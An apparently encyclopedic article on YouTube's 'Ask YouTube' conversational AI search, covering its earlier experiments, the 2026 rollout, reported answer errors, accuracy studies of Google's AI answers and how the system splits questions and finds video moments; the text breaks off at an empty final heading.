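# Ask YouTube: Google's conversational AI search for YouTube

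## YouTube search and its AI experiments before April 2026

Ask YouTube is a search mode on YouTube, Google's video site. It takes a question in ordinary language and returns AI-written text, full-length videos, Shorts (YouTube's short vertical videos) and clips that start at the relevant moment. Signed-in users in the United States aged 13 and over can open it from the search bar on the web, in the phone app and on televisions, but not in supervised children's accounts or the separate YouTube Kids app, McNeal reported in *YouTube's chat-style search lands on mobile* (2026).

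Users can ask Ask YouTube long, specific questions. When YouTube (2026) presented the feature at I/O, Google's annual developer conference, in May 2026, its examples were a parent seeking tips on teaching a child to ride a bike and a viewer looking for reviews of cozy games to play before bedtime. A desktop test had begun on 27 April, at first for subscribers to the paid YouTube Premium service. By 13 October, the company had opened the search to all US users on computers, phones and connected televisions, according to Hutchinson (2026). Before the April test, YouTube had spent about two and a half years running other AI experiments on the site, one of which it dropped.

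### How ordinary YouTube search ranks videos

People upload more than 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, according to YouTube's help page on search. Albergotti reported in the Semafor news article *How YouTube is navigating an AI tightrope* (2026) that the total had reached 20 billion videos by July 2026. A conventional search takes the few words a person types and returns a ranked list of videos.

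YouTube says its search ranking prioritizes relevance, engagement and quality. Relevance is how well a video's title, tags, description and content match the query. Engagement is how other people responded to the video, particularly how long those who made the same search watched it. Quality depends more on the channel, which the system checks for signs of expertise, authoritativeness and trustworthiness on the topic. The importance of each element varies with the type of search, and YouTube gives no weights.

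In a YouTube search for "fix garage door opener", a video tends to rank higher if its title and description contain those words, if earlier searchers who typed the same thing chose it and kept watching, and if its channel has a good record on home repairs. Two people can get different results for the same search because YouTube can also use each person's search and watch history to reorder the list, unless that person has turned the history off. YouTube says that it does not accept payment for a better position in these results or favour videos that Google owns.

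YouTube search returns a column of thumbnails, each representing a whole video. The searcher picks one and looks for the relevant part. Albergotti points out that clicking on a video was the only way to get the information. This suits creators (the people and organisations that publish on YouTube channels), who want the views. It also helps YouTube rank results, because the engagement signal depends on people choosing a result and watching it. A results page that supplied the answer could reduce both views and engagement data, and every attempt to put AI into YouTube search has raised this concern.

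### Language models and Google's AI search

A large language model is an AI model trained on an enormous body of text, and often on images and sound, to predict what comes next in a sequence. It answers a question one fragment at a time. Google calls its models Gemini. Training gives a model no knowledge of later events, and a model can produce a false statement as fluently as a true one. Companies therefore often ground their models, which means that software first retrieves relevant sources, such as web pages or a video's transcript, and adds them to the model's input so that the answer doesn't depend on training alone. The answer can still be wrong if the software retrieves the wrong source, the source is mistaken, or the model misstates a correct one.

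Google had put such models into web search before it put them into YouTube search. AI Overviews, which Google began showing widely in 2024, are short summaries above the ordinary results. They "provide key information about a topic or question", with links, according to Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025). Users cannot turn them off. They can only choose a "Web" filter after searching, which shows just text links, according to Google's 2024 help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*.

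Google's AI Overviews had a rough start. In its May 2024 blog post *AI Overviews*, Google acknowledged that people had found "odd and erroneous" summaries. The best-known examples advised people to put glue on pizza and to eat rocks. Google also said that a very large number of the screenshots in circulation were fake.

AI Mode goes further by making the whole search a conversation, in which a user asks a question, reads a composed answer with links, and asks follow-up questions. Platformer's March 2025 newsletter column *Google's new AI Mode is a preview of the future of search* described the first version, which ran on a customised Gemini 2.0 and drew on Google's search index for real-time and local business information. It also searched several related topics at the same time, a technique called query fan-out that Ask YouTube would later use on videos. When confidence in an answer was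 low, the system could show links instead.

Platformer's columnist tried the glue and rock questions again, and AI Mode advised against both. He got fewer links than Google had shown in its demonstration, and no AI answer to some questions about politics. He was more concerned about websites, because he thought prominent links would not guarantee clicks. AI Overviews had answered many people well enough that they never clicked a link. His example was Chegg, an online education company whose business collapsed as ChatGPT and then Google offered for free what it sold for $14.95 a month.

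Google offered AI Mode to paying subscribers in March 2025, opened it to all US users on 20 May, and brought it to more than 40 countries in October. By May 2026, it had more than one billion monthly users, according to company figures reported by the marketing news site PPC Land.

### The question tool under the video

YouTube's first experiment of this kind did not change search. On 6 November 2023, the company announced two small trials in a forum post, *Testing new experimental generative AI features*. One sorted the comments under popular videos into themes. The other placed an "Ask" button beneath selected videos. Viewers could tap it to type a question about the video, choose a suggested question or ask for related videos, all while the video kept playing. On some academic videos, the tool also offered quizzes.

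Only a small number of people had the tool on the first day. YouTube said that Premium members in the United States with Android phones would be able to join within weeks through youtube.com/new, the page where subscribers opt in to experiments. The few replies under the post were mostly negative. One user called the tool "a feature nobody asked for" and added, "I just want videos." These complaints are too few to show what viewers in general thought, but a YouTube executive made the same objection when the company explained why it had given up on a later experiment.

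The tool then spread slowly:

- In September 2024 YouTube began extending it to all US Premium members on Android, for long-form videos (the ordinary kind, as opposed to Shorts) in English. The company's examples were practical. Someone watching a cooking video could ask for a shopping list or for the quantities to double the recipe.
- An iPhone version followed, as PhoneArena's *YouTube Premium users get several new experimental features to try out* reported.
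- In June 2025 YouTube announced that some US viewers without Premium would get it on ordinary videos. Until then non-subscribers had seen it only on certain academic ones.
- It also reached the United Kingdom, which Google's *Our latest commitments in AI and learning* presented as a way to make learning from videos easier.
- After a test on smart TVs, game consoles and streaming devices, which Gadget Hacks' *YouTube TV Ask Button with Gemini* described, YouTube (2026) announced the television version on 31 March 2026. Viewers could speak a question into the remote control's microphone.

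Accounts of the tool's age differ because it was tested for so long. YouTube dates the launch on phones and the web to 2025. The button had been in the mobile app as a test since 2023, according to 9to5Google's *YouTube's conversational 'Ask' button is rolling out to TV apps*.

More than 20 million people used the Ask button in December 2025 to simplify difficult terms or summarise a video's main points, according to *The global campus*, a YouTube post about learning on the site. This is the only usage figure from the period. It is large for a tool that appeared only on selected videos, but a small share of a daily audience that the same post puts in the billions. It does not measure whether the answers were right or whether people used the button again.

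### The AI clip carousel

In June 2025 YouTube announced an experiment that added an "AI-powered search results carousel" to its search results, in the same post announcing wider access to the question tool. In YouTube's example, the results page for "best beaches in Hawaii" could open with clips rather than the usual list. The clips showed snorkelling spots and volcanic beaches from several creators' videos, each with a short description, along with more videos for planning the day.

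Only Premium members in the United States could opt in to the carousel, which appeared only in the phone app and for some searches, mainly about shopping, travel and things to do in a particular place. Search Engine Journal's *YouTube Tests AI Features To Improve Search & Discovery* includes a screenshot of the carousel for the query "best noise canceling headphones."

BetaNews' *Google Expands its AI Overviews to YouTube App, Starting with U.S. Premium* described the layout in more detail. The system played the clip that seemed to answer the query best at the top. Smaller thumbnails underneath linked to the next-ranked clips, which were either other moments in the same video or parts of different ones. AI-written paragraphs below the clips answered the query in plain English. The AI generated only this text, and all the footage came from real videos.

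Ordinary search ranks videos based partly on who is searching. The carousel instead selected passages for the information in them and, according to Albergotti, did not use a viewer's habits or favourite creators. He describes the product as slideshows of stitched-together segments that emphasised the knowledge in videos over their creators, and calls the move controversial for that reason.

From the first week, some of the concern about the carousel was financial. Entrepreneur's *YouTube's New AI Search Feature Has a Catch* compared it to AI Overviews and warned that people might find their answer without opening a video, which would reduce the creator's watch time. Someone who only wanted the names of three good beaches, for example, could read them in the paragraph, glance at a few seconds of video and leave. YouTube released no figures showing how many people did this.

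According to Android Authority's *YouTube is expanding its powerful new search feature to more Premium users* (2025), YouTube was extending the experiment on 11 August 2025 to more Premium subscribers in the United States, on both iPhone and Android. The experiment was due to end on 20 August, with a wider release possible afterwards. That release never came, and the carousel "quietly vanished", in Albergotti's words.

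Such an ending is normal for YouTube, whose page about youtube.com/new warns subscribers that some experiments run for a limited time and that not all of them will go live. The end date had been public, so the disappearance alone proves little. Almost a year later, in July 2026, Emily Moxley, YouTube's vice president of product management, gave Albergotti an explanation: "People just didn't like it." She said that viewers want to hear from creators and that YouTube cannot replace the stories and information creators supply.

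YouTube published no data to support this, such as how many people saw the carousel, how many scrolled past it, or how watch time changed on the videos it quoted. Moxley was also discussing an abandoned product while promoting its successor, which gave her a reason to present a tidy lesson. Her statement is still the best evidence available, since she ran the product side and would have seen the data. If users disliked the carousel, they did so despite having volunteered to try new features, which would probably make them more forgiving than most.

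Her reason is harder to accept as it stands, because the carousel did let viewers hear from creators. Every clip in it was a creator's own footage. But it removed the rest of the video, the viewer's own preferences from the ranking, and much of the creator's visibility. People may have missed any of these. They may equally have found the AI text useless, or disliked having a block of clips between them and the list they were used to.

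Albergotti takes the episode as further evidence that people crave authentic human experiences as the world becomes more automated, and he thinks it should calm creators who fear that AI will replace them. The test doesn't support so broad a conclusion. It showed only that one way of cutting up human videos failed in one app, for a few kinds of search. Viewers never had to choose between human and machine-made video, and Albergotti himself mentions studies in which people preferred AI "slop" to better human work.

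It did influence what came next. Albergotti reports that YouTube has now ruled out merging clips into a single AI-generated answer video.

### From the learning hub to a prototype

The idea for Ask YouTube came from the site's learning hub at youtube.com/learning, a curated collection that Albergotti likens to a virtual classroom. Learning is a large part of what people do on YouTube. The company counted more than 5.5 billion views of learning and how-to videos in the United States in June 2025. In an older post about courses and quizzes, YouTube cited a study in which 93% of viewers reported using the site to gather information.

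Sandie Gong, the product lead for Ask YouTube, told Albergotti that her team noticed some visitors making requests the hub wasn't meant for, such as "plan me a 7-day trip to San Francisco" and "how to survive a zombie apocalypse", and that the tool handled them really well. These visitors described a task and its conditions, whereas a normal search would have had three or four keywords. Gong did not say how many such requests there were or when the team noticed them, so her account is more useful for explaining where the idea came from than for measuring demand.

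The team built a quick prototype, and executives liked it. One early query came from somebody about to visit the Sphere, a dome-shaped venue in Las Vegas: "I'm afraid of heights. What is it like in section 400 of the Sphere?" The prototype returned a video shot from that section. Gong used the example to contrast YouTube with chatbots, which can only describe the view in words.

The example is well chosen because the person asking wanted to know how it would feel to sit in the Sphere, and a few seconds of footage answer that better than a paragraph. Keyword search could probably also have found a video of the Sphere, and perhaps even one from section 400. For many other questions, such as the Sphere's opening hours, text is faster and more convenient than video.

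Moxley gave a more commercial motive. She said efficiency has always been "at a premium" in search, and that if YouTube is too slow, people will look for the answer in text on the web. This is slightly at odds with her explanation of the carousel's failure, since the carousel was also efficient. Together, her remarks suggest that YouTube wanted to get searchers to the useful part of a video faster while keeping the creator in view when they got there. YouTube tested that design with Premium subscribers in April 2026.

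### Two tools with one name

YouTube kept its 2023 question tool when Ask YouTube arrived and gave it the same name. In an older version of the tool's help page, YouTube called it "the conversational AI tool" and limited it to US Premium members over 18, apart from a small number of non-subscribers on academic videos. On the current help page, YouTube calls it "Ask YouTube on the watch page", meaning the page where a single video plays.

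Ask YouTube in the search bar is for people who have a question but no video yet, and its answers can draw on the whole catalogue, while Ask YouTube on the watch page takes questions about the video a viewer has already chosen. The two tools partly overlap, because the watch-page tool also recommends related videos and both use information from the wider web as well as from YouTube.

Press coverage further blurs the distinction between the watch-page tool and the search feature. When the watch-page tool came to some live streams in November 2026, *Ask YouTube now lets you catch up on live streams* (Oberoi, 2026) described this as an expansion of "Ask YouTube" and cited the search feature's October arrival on phones as background, as though the two were one product. The distinction matters most outside the United States. The watch-page tool works in more than 40 languages, and viewers in India,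 Japan and the United Kingdom can use it to ask questions about a video, but they cannot run an Ask YouTube search.

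## The April 2026 test with US Premium subscribers

YouTube began testing Ask YouTube on 27 April 2026, the date McNeal (2026) gave for the desktop debut in *YouTube's chat-style search experiment is coming to mobile devices*, published by Android Authority in August. An earlier article on the same site, *YouTube is testing a chat-style search that cuts the scrolling* (2026), came out on 28 April and described the test as running "from today". McNeal's date is more reliable because a site that reports an announcement a day late can easily repeat the announcement's "today".

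The test was open to YouTube Premium members in the United States, aged 18 or over, who searched in English on a desktop computer and opted in at youtube.com/new. MediaPost's *Google Tests 'Ask YouTube' AI Search* (2026) reported that YouTube planned to end the test on 8 June, after six weeks. According to Schwartz's *YouTube testing new search experience, Ask YouTube*, the company was already working on expanding access to people without Premium.

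Some early reaction was hostile. The two top-rated comments under MacRumors' *YouTube Tests AI-Powered 'Ask YouTube' Conversational Search Feature* (2026) had 17 votes each. One commenter complained that nobody had asked for a conversational interface, and the other joked that a request to filter out AI "slop" would leave about ten videos. Like the replies to YouTube's 2023 question tool, these comments were more about the idea than the product.

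### The results page

Participants who opted in saw an "Ask YouTube" button in the search bar. Clicking it brought up suggested prompts, according to Engadget's *YouTube is testing an AI search mode*, and they could pick one or type a question. YouTube's standard example was planning a three-day road trip from San Francisco to Santa Barbara. The answer would be a step-by-step itinerary with local tips and must-see stops, and the user could then ask where to find good coffee along the route.

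The page took a moment to load. From top to bottom, it contained:

- an AI-written title and subheading
- a summary, as a paragraph or a bulleted list
- a main video that opened at a passage related to the question
- citations, followed by galleries of long-form videos and Shorts
- suggested prompts for further questions and a box for typing a follow-up.

According to YouTube's help page, videos played from the most relevant moment when the user hovered over them. Each video showed its title and the creator's channel name. Users could ask follow-up questions in the same thread to narrow a request without retyping it.

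This layout reversed the order of the AI clip carousel. Search Engine Journal's *Google Tests 'Ask YouTube' Conversational Search Experiment* (2026) pointed out that Ask YouTube opened with text and used videos as supporting sources and related results. Opening with text is somewhat at odds with Moxley's remark that viewers want to hear from creators, but the page also surrounded the text with whole videos and showed who had made them.

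### Two reporters try it

Jay Peters of the technology site The Verge tried several searches at the start of the test. His prompt "short history of Apollo 11 moon landing" produced a text summary of the mission and a bulleted list of milestones, including the landing and Neil Armstrong's first step. MobileSyrup reported that the results included timestamped videos of the launch, the splashdown and moments on the lunar surface. The Decoder's *Google's "Ask YouTube" turns video search into a conversation* also describes galleries sorted by topic. Apollo 11 suits this kind of page well because the facts are settled and there is plenty of footage.

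Ask YouTube then suggested further prompts. Dataconomy reported that "Who were the Apollo 11 astronauts" led to a grid with detailed profiles of Armstrong, Buzz Aldrin and Michael Collins. "Apollo 11 conspiracy theories" led only to an ordinary list of YouTube search results.

Google may have left out the text on purpose. It holds back AI Overviews on "sensitive, explicit, rapidly evolving, or dangerous topics", according to company guidance quoted in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026). A similar rule on YouTube would explain the missing text, though any such rule didn't cover suggested prompts, because Ask YouTube had suggested this one. Showing only a list avoids the risk of an AI-written account of a hoax theory, but it leaves users to sort through the videos on their own.

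Peters also asked, "What is the Steam Controller". The games company Valve has made two gamepads with that name, an old one that it had discontinued and a new one that US outlets were reviewing that week. The page gave an overview, linked to Valve's promotional video and showed longer reviews and Shorts. But its text included the false claim that the old controller had no joysticks.

The error concerned a plain fact about a consumer product, and someone who had never held the old controller would have had no reason to doubt the claim. We can't tell from the error alone whether a reviewer made the mistake in a video or the model garbled a comparison between the two controllers.

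Matt Southern, who wrote the Search Engine Journal article, asked about reactions to Claude Opus 4.7, a language model from Anthropic. The results page was titled "User Reactions to Claude Opus 4.7" and had a subheading, a summary paragraph and a video that opened at a related section. Citations, related videos and Shorts followed.

He then typed "how does it compare to GPT 5.5", referring to a model from Anthropic's rival OpenAI. The system worked out what "it" meant from the earlier exchange and produced a comparison table with links to the videos that had supplied the data. An ordinary YouTube search cannot assemble a table from several videos. Southern described the format of the answers but did not report checking the table against the videos.

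The two reporters' published searches produced five AI-written answers and one list, with one known error. Even if the five answers were a random sample and the other four contained no mistakes, a 95% confidence interval for the share of answers with an error would run from about 0.5% to 72%. The sample was not random, because the reporters chose the questions, and they could notice only the mistakes they knew enough to recognise.

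Press coverage also makes the Steam Controller error look more common than it was, because Engadget, The Decoder, MobileSyrup, Dataconomy and Android Authority were all retelling Peters's test. The trials do show that Ask YouTube could make a factual error on a simple question, could follow a conversation from one question to the next, and did not write an answer to every query.

### Error rates in Google's AI Overviews

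Larger studies have measured errors in Google's other AI answers. Oumi, an AI start-up, examined 4,326 Google searches on behalf of The New York Times to find out how often AI Overviews were correct. It used SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions with one right answer each. Search Engine Land reported that AI Overviews were accurate 85% of the time in October 2025, when they ran on Gemini 2, and 91% in February 2026, after the upgrade to Gemini 3.

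Oumi also checked whether the linked sources supported the correct answers. According to The Decoder, 37% of correct answers lacked full support in October, rising to 56% in February. Combining these figures with the accuracy results shows that the share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% to about 40%, even though accuracy improved. Google said the study had "serious holes". Benchmark questions can also be harder than everyday searches, so the error rate in ordinary use may be lower than 9%.

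Xu and colleagues looked only at whether the cited pages supported the claims in AI Overviews. Between 13 March and 21 April 2026, they ran 55,393 trending searches from a US location and collected the 7,583 AI Overviews that appeared. They used a language model to split the summaries into 98,020 factual claims and compare each claim with the full text of the cited pages.

In the comparison, 11.0% of the claims lacked proper support. Most of these, 7.0% of all claims, had no basis in the text the researchers could retrieve. One example was a statement that Coachella tickets were on sale at a particular ticket site, which none of the sources mentioned. Another 2.7% contradicted a source. For example, an AI Overview described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, but according to the cited pages, the spacecraft would only loop around it. For the remaining 1.4% or so, the sources disagreed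 with each other.

To test the method, two people independently reviewed 100 of the model's verdicts. After settling their disagreements, they agreed with 98. Only the other two verdicts were too generous, so there is little sign that the model inflated the count.

The researchers excluded links to YouTube and eight other social platforms because automated tools have trouble collecting their content. Yet AI Overviews cited YouTube more than any other site, with 5.5% of all citations. If a claim came from a video and the cited web pages didn't mention it, the method would have counted it as unsupported. Some of the 7.0% may therefore be sound claims whose evidence the researchers did not examine.

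They also found that a source's credibility had little to do with whether the claims matched it. A summary could cite a reputable site and still misreport it. The same may be true of videos, so Ask YouTube could choose good channels and still put inaccurate text above their videos.

### Answers drawn from YouTube videos

*Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello, 2026) provides the closest available evidence. The researchers studied Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that could search for and cite YouTube videos. They gave it 1,000 medical, 1,000 general-knowledge and 109 economic questions, and asked for claims supported by YouTube videos. After removing very short claims and those that cited more than one video, they had 11,943 pairs of a claim and its cited video.

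For every video, the researchers made their own transcript with speech-recognition software and added the title, description and upload date. They gave this material and the claim to three language models from different companies, which judged separately whether the video supported the claim. The researchers counted a claim as an error if the video did not support it, even if the claim was true.

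The share of unsupported claims varied by subject and by which model judged them. It was between 3.7% and 6.5% with Google's Gemini 3 Flash and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, and between 12.2% and 18.7% with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, mainly because GPT-5.2 was stricter about exaggeration. It classified more than 60% of the claims it rejected as overstated versions of something the video did contain. The other two models mostly flagged specific details, such as an exact date or a name, that appeared nowhere in the material. Outright contradictions were a minority of the rejected claims for all three.

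The width of that range matters because there is no single correct error rate. People draw the line between summary and exaggeration in different places. If a video says that a stretch may ease back pain and the AI text says that it relieves back pain, one careful reader would accept this as a fair summary and another would mark it as wrong. The researchers compared the judges with two human annotators on about 200 claims, and agreement varied from 80% to 95%.

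Claims failed more often when they were longer, used different words from the video, or strayed from the meaning of its transcript. This is consistent with a model adding details from its training to what it found in the video, though the researchers note that a correlation cannot prove it.

Transcripts also miss anything shown in a video but not spoken. When the researchers gave Gemini 3 Flash the footage for a balanced subsample of 997 pairs, about 125 claims, roughly a quarter of those that had failed, moved from unsupported to supported. A study that relies only on transcripts will therefore count some accurate claims as errors, especially for videos that demonstrate something, such as a repair or a dance step.

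### Why these rates may not apply to Ask YouTube

None of the three studies tested Ask YouTube, and they define an error differently. Oumi's test compares answers with the truth, so it would have counted the false statement about the Steam Controller as an error. Anyone can upload a video to YouTube, so a reviewer in a cited video could have wrongly said that the old controller had no joysticks. The AI text would then have matched its source, and the other two studies might not have counted it as an error.

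Ask YouTube also uses different source material, drawing on both videos and the web, so its answers fall somewhere between the web summaries that Xu and colleagues examined and the video claims in the Gemini audit. With video, speech-recognition software can transcribe a name or number incorrectly, and what appears on screen can conflict with what the speaker says. There is too little evidence to say whether these problems make video-based answers less accurate overall, and Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello do not claim that they do.

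The questions also differed from those YouTube promotes the feature for, such as planning a road trip. More than half of the trending searches in the AI Overviews study were about sport, and the benchmark questions had short, fixed answers. A road-trip plan has no single right answer. None of these methods would detect a plan that contains only true statements but is still bad, perhaps because the drive on the second day is too long.

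Selection could also make the rates differ. Google shows an AI Overview only when its systems have high confidence in the result, so the measured rates exclude answers it chose not to show. An Ask YouTube user explicitly requests an AI answer. Peters's conspiracy search shows that the feature could still return a plain list, but YouTube has not said how readily it does so.

Finally, the models change quickly. Accuracy in Oumi's test rose by six percentage points in four months when Google moved to a newer Gemini model. The video audit used Gemini 2.5 Pro, and by May 2026 Google had introduced Gemini 3.5 Flash. A newer model could well make fewer mistakes, but Oumi's results suggest that better accuracy can come with weaker sourcing.

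Ask YouTube's clips can make its answers easier to check. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello argue that video citations are hard to verify because a reader can search a web page for a passage in seconds but may have to hunt through a long video. A clip that starts at the relevant moment removes much of that work if it covers the claim in question. But a summary paragraph can contain half a dozen claims, and a clip that confirms one may leave the others unchecked.

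For now, the Gemini audit is the best guide to what users should expect. Most statements probably reflect the videos they are based on, but a minority add or exaggerate something in the same confident tone.

### YouTube's warnings

YouTube warned subscribers on the test's sign-up page that "quality and accuracy may vary" and asked them to give each response a thumbs up or thumbs down, with an optional explanation.

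On its help page, YouTube tells users to check important information in more than one place and not to rely on the responses for medical, legal, financial or other professional advice. It says the responses are for information only and do not reflect its views. It also recommends asking several versions of a question and requesting different opinions.

Users can catch some errors by rephrasing a question, because if two answers conflict, at least one is wrong. But matching answers may both rest on the same mistaken video, so rephrasing is no substitute for checking an independent source.

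The warning about professional advice covers subjects that people look up on video. In the Gemini audit, two of the three judges found a lower rate of unsupported claims in the medical answers, just under 4%, than in the general ones. But even a low rate is a concern, because a wrong dose or an overstated benefit can do more harm than an error about a joystick. The warnings also work only if people act on them, and the errors in that audit were mostly of a kind that gives readers no reason to check.

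### The I/O announcement

On 28 April, Android Authority predicted that the future of Ask YouTube would depend on the test. If Premium members used it and put up with its mistakes, it might reach more people. Otherwise, YouTube would probably abandon it, as it had other search experiments.

On 19 May 2026, with almost three weeks of the six-week test left, Google presented Ask YouTube at I/O alongside new Gemini models and a redesigned Google search box. Axios' *Google unveils broad new push to put AI everywhere* reported that the search was still in testing but would become more widely available that summer. YouTube said in its own post that it planned to bring the feature to all users "soon".

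This was a much firmer commitment than YouTube had made in April, when it said only that it was working on an expansion. The post included no figures from the test, such as how many subscribers joined, how often they returned or how many answers they marked as wrong. Google may have had encouraging data by then, or it may have decided on a wider release before the test began.

YouTube opened the search to signed-in desktop users in the United States on 6 July, according to PPC Land's *YouTube blocks Ask search feature for viewers under 13* (2026). The test had been due to end four weeks earlier.

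## How Ask YouTube puts an answer together

YouTube has not published a technical paper on Ask YouTube. The public account of how it works comes from Google's announcements in May 2026, YouTube's help page, a Q&A the company posted in July, and Albergotti's interviews with Moxley and Gong. These sources agree on the outline. Albergotti writes that the software breaks a complex question into simpler ones, runs them through YouTube's existing search systems, organises the results and opens each video at the moment that answers the question. An AI model writes the text between the videos.

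YouTube's usual example, "plan a 3-day roadtrip from San Francisco to Santa Barbara", shows why one search may not be enough. A traveller needs a route, some stops, two places to sleep and perhaps a warning about a closed road. One video might cover all of this, but the answers are more likely to be spread across several videos by people who took different trips.

### Splitting the question

Google's name for the first step is query fan-out. For AI Mode, the company defined this as "breaking down your question into subtopics and issuing a multitude of queries" in Google's *Introducing AI Mode in the UK*. YouTube has not shown which smaller questions Ask YouTube produces for any prompt. For the road trip, they might look like this (the list is an illustration, not output from the system):

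- San Francisco to Santa Barbara coast drive, route and times
- best stops in Monterey and Big Sur
- where to stay near San Luis Obispo
- where to eat on the Central Coast
- Highway 1 closures this week

All but the last resemble things people already type into YouTube, and the software handles short searches better. Many search systems turn each query and each video into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and those with similar meanings get similar numbers. A request with five separate needs still gets only one embedding, which may fall somewhere between all five and match none of them closely.

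Chakraborty, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MARQUIS*, measured how much splitting a request can help. They built a research system with much the same steps as YouTube describes and gave it long, detailed requests about real-world events. When they searched with each request whole, the top ten results contained 19% of the relevant videos on average. When a language model first split the request and the system merged the results of the separate searches, the average rose to 64%. The road-trip prompt is much shorter than those requests, so splitting it would probably help less.

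How a system merges the lists affects which videos rank highest. One common method gives a video 1/(*K* + its rank) points for every list it appears in, where *K* is a constant, often 60, and adds up the points. Suppose a general video about the whole drive comes fifth in three of the road-trip lists. It scores 3/65, or about 0.046. An excellent video about Big Sur that comes first in one list and appears in no other scores only 1/61, or about 0.016, so it ranks much lower. Another method judges each video only by its best match with any one of the smaller questions, which helps specialized videos like the one about Big Sur. This second method put relevant videos slightly nearer the top in the *MARQUIS* tests.

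YouTube has not said which method it uses. It may not merge the lists, because a results page can have a separate section for each smaller question. The Decoder described an Apollo 11 answer with galleries sorted by topic, which is consistent with that design but doesn't prove it.

Splitting the request badly can spoil the answer before any search has run. "Three days" applies to the whole trip, but a search for stops in Big Sur doesn't indicate how many will fit. PPC Land (2026) reported that YouTube added "on a budget" to the example in July. If the model applies the budget only to the question about hotels, the answer may recommend a cheap motel and an expensive restaurant. A missing question is harder to notice than a poor one. Without a search for road closures, the page could show a route along a closed road with no visible sign of the error.

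### Choosing the videos

The smaller questions go to YouTube's existing search systems. YouTube says on its help page that the ranking for Ask YouTube "prioritizes relevance, engagement, and quality", the same three criteria as in standard search.

Reusing these systems could help with unusual prompts, an advantage YouTube does not mention. Hardly anyone has typed the full road-trip prompt before, so there is little record of what people watched after searching for it. Far more people have searched for stops in Big Sur. If the ranking uses engagement data for each smaller question separately, splitting the prompt lets it draw on those more common searches. The same data could also favour old videos. A popular 2019 tour of a motel may have years of watch time even if the motel has since closed.

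Answers cannot include playlists or Premium-only videos. If a creator filmed the drive in three parts, the series could not appear as a playlist, although the rule doesn't seem to bar the separate episodes. The available catalogue is therefore a little smaller than in the I/O announcement, where YouTube promised the most relevant videos "across all of YouTube's catalogue".

AI-generated videos are eligible to appear in Ask YouTube's answers and get no special treatment. "We want to give people the videos that they want to watch," Gong told Albergotti, "however it's created." That is reasonable for an explanation of a song's lyrics, where viewers can judge the argument, but riskier for travel, where they rely on the footage to show what a place looks like.

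Some people have tried to use Ask YouTube to find a video they watched before. In July it could not search a user's watch history, though Moxley said there was "no technical reason" why it never could. Without the history, a system has only the person's description of the video. *Beyond Closed-Pool Video Retrieval* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of search with 1,440 descriptions written to resemble hazy memories of YouTube videos up to an hour long. Each AI model could make two web searches and collect two links from each search. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, found the right video 57.0% of the time, compared with 72.8% for people. A watch history would make the task much easier by cutting billions of candidates to perhaps a few thousand.

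Even a precise description can lead to the wrong video. *Towards Agentic Video Corpus Moment Retrieval* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a system called RELAY on 4,866 YouTube videos of human activities, using almost 17,000 detailed descriptions of moments in them. RELAY compares a description with individual frames, shortlists ten videos, and has a language model rank them using written notes on what each one shows. It ranked the right video first 66% of the time and in the top ten 88% of the time.

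A single mislabeled object caused one of RELAY's failures. The description mentioned a dryer, but the notes on the correct video described a man taking clothes out of a washing machine, so RELAY chose another video whose notes did mention a dryer. Ask YouTube could make a similar mistake on the road trip if it described Big Sur's Bixby Bridge only as a bridge by the sea.

These percentages are not estimates for Ask YouTube. YouTube has far more videos to search, which makes the job harder, but it also has titles, descriptions and years of viewing data that RELAY did not use. Many road-trip questions have dozens of acceptable videos, but the test counted only one as correct. The top-ten figure is more encouraging for a page that shows several videos, because a viewer can skip a bad main video and try another.

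### Finding the moment

Moment retrieval is the task of finding the part of a video that answers a question. A viewer asking about Big Sur, for example, may need a section that starts eleven minutes into a good 25-minute travel video. In *I/O 2026* (2026), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, presented moment retrieval as the most important part of Ask YouTube, which "jumps right to the part of the video most relevant to you".

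A transcript helps because every line has a time attached. Software can cut it into overlapping stretches, compare each with the question and start the video where the best match begins. But speech is often vague, and if the narrator stands on a cliff and says "this was our favourite stop", the transcript alone may not reveal where she is. Chapters can help, because the creator marks each of these sections of the video with a heading and a start time. A chapter headed "Day 2: Big Sur" at 11:20 gives both the location and a starting point. The video's title shows that the trip is a drive down the Californian coast.

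In July, YouTube told creators that titles and chapters help its systems match parts of their videos to viewers' questions, as Search Engine Land also reported. YouTube has not mentioned transcripts in its explanations of Ask YouTube. The feature probably uses them anyway, since YouTube's ordinary search counts a video's content towards relevance, and a transcript is an easy way to make speech searchable.

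The length of the stretches matters. In *Topic-to-Timestamp Alignment by Constrained Evidence Selection*, a 2026 paper on matching topics to times in recordings, researchers replaced 30-second stretches with 90-second ones and combined more than one search method. The share of topics for which the right stretch was among the five best candidates rose from 31.9% to 50.0%. They also made the language model choose from the retrieved stretches instead of writing a time of its own, so that it could not invent one. On a larger and easier set of 600 topics, 37% of the results were within 30 seconds of the right time, but the average error was more than ten minutes because some results were in the wrong part of the recording.

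Software has to examine a video's frames to find things that people show but don't mention, and examining every frame takes a lot of computing. *Catching Hallucinated Citations in Video-LLM Question Answering* (2026) describes a system that captions one frame every five seconds, or about 120 for a ten-minute video, so it can miss a road sign that is visible for three seconds. Google has a newer method that lets Gemini choose which frames to inspect, but it has promised this only for the watch-page tool, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google To Bring New Video Understanding Tech To Ask YouTube*.

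RELAY's results give some idea of how often such systems find both the right video and the right moment. Researchers score a moment by dividing the time it shares with the reference answer by the total time the two cover together. If the reference runs from 1:00 to 1:40 and the system chooses 1:20 to 2:00, they share 20 of 60 seconds, so the score is one third. RELAY found the right video and scored at least one half on the moment for only 22% of the descriptions. Adding two seconds to each end of its choices raised this to 25%.

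Much of that shortfall comes from the scoring, because people also disagree about where a moment starts and ends. When five annotators marked the same moments in a related set of videos, one person's choice scored at least one half against the others' typical choice only 52% of the time. RELAY's choices did so 44% of the time, and their midpoints were usually about five seconds from the annotators', as close as another person's would have been.

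Ask YouTube's task is also easier than the one being scored, because it needs only a good starting point and the viewer decides when to stop. Starting a clip five seconds early does little harm, but starting late can cut off the sentence the viewer needed, so it would make sense for YouTube to err on the early side. However, the videos in the RELAY test averaged only two minutes, and an hour-long travel film has many more places where a clip could wrongly start.

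### What the clip adds

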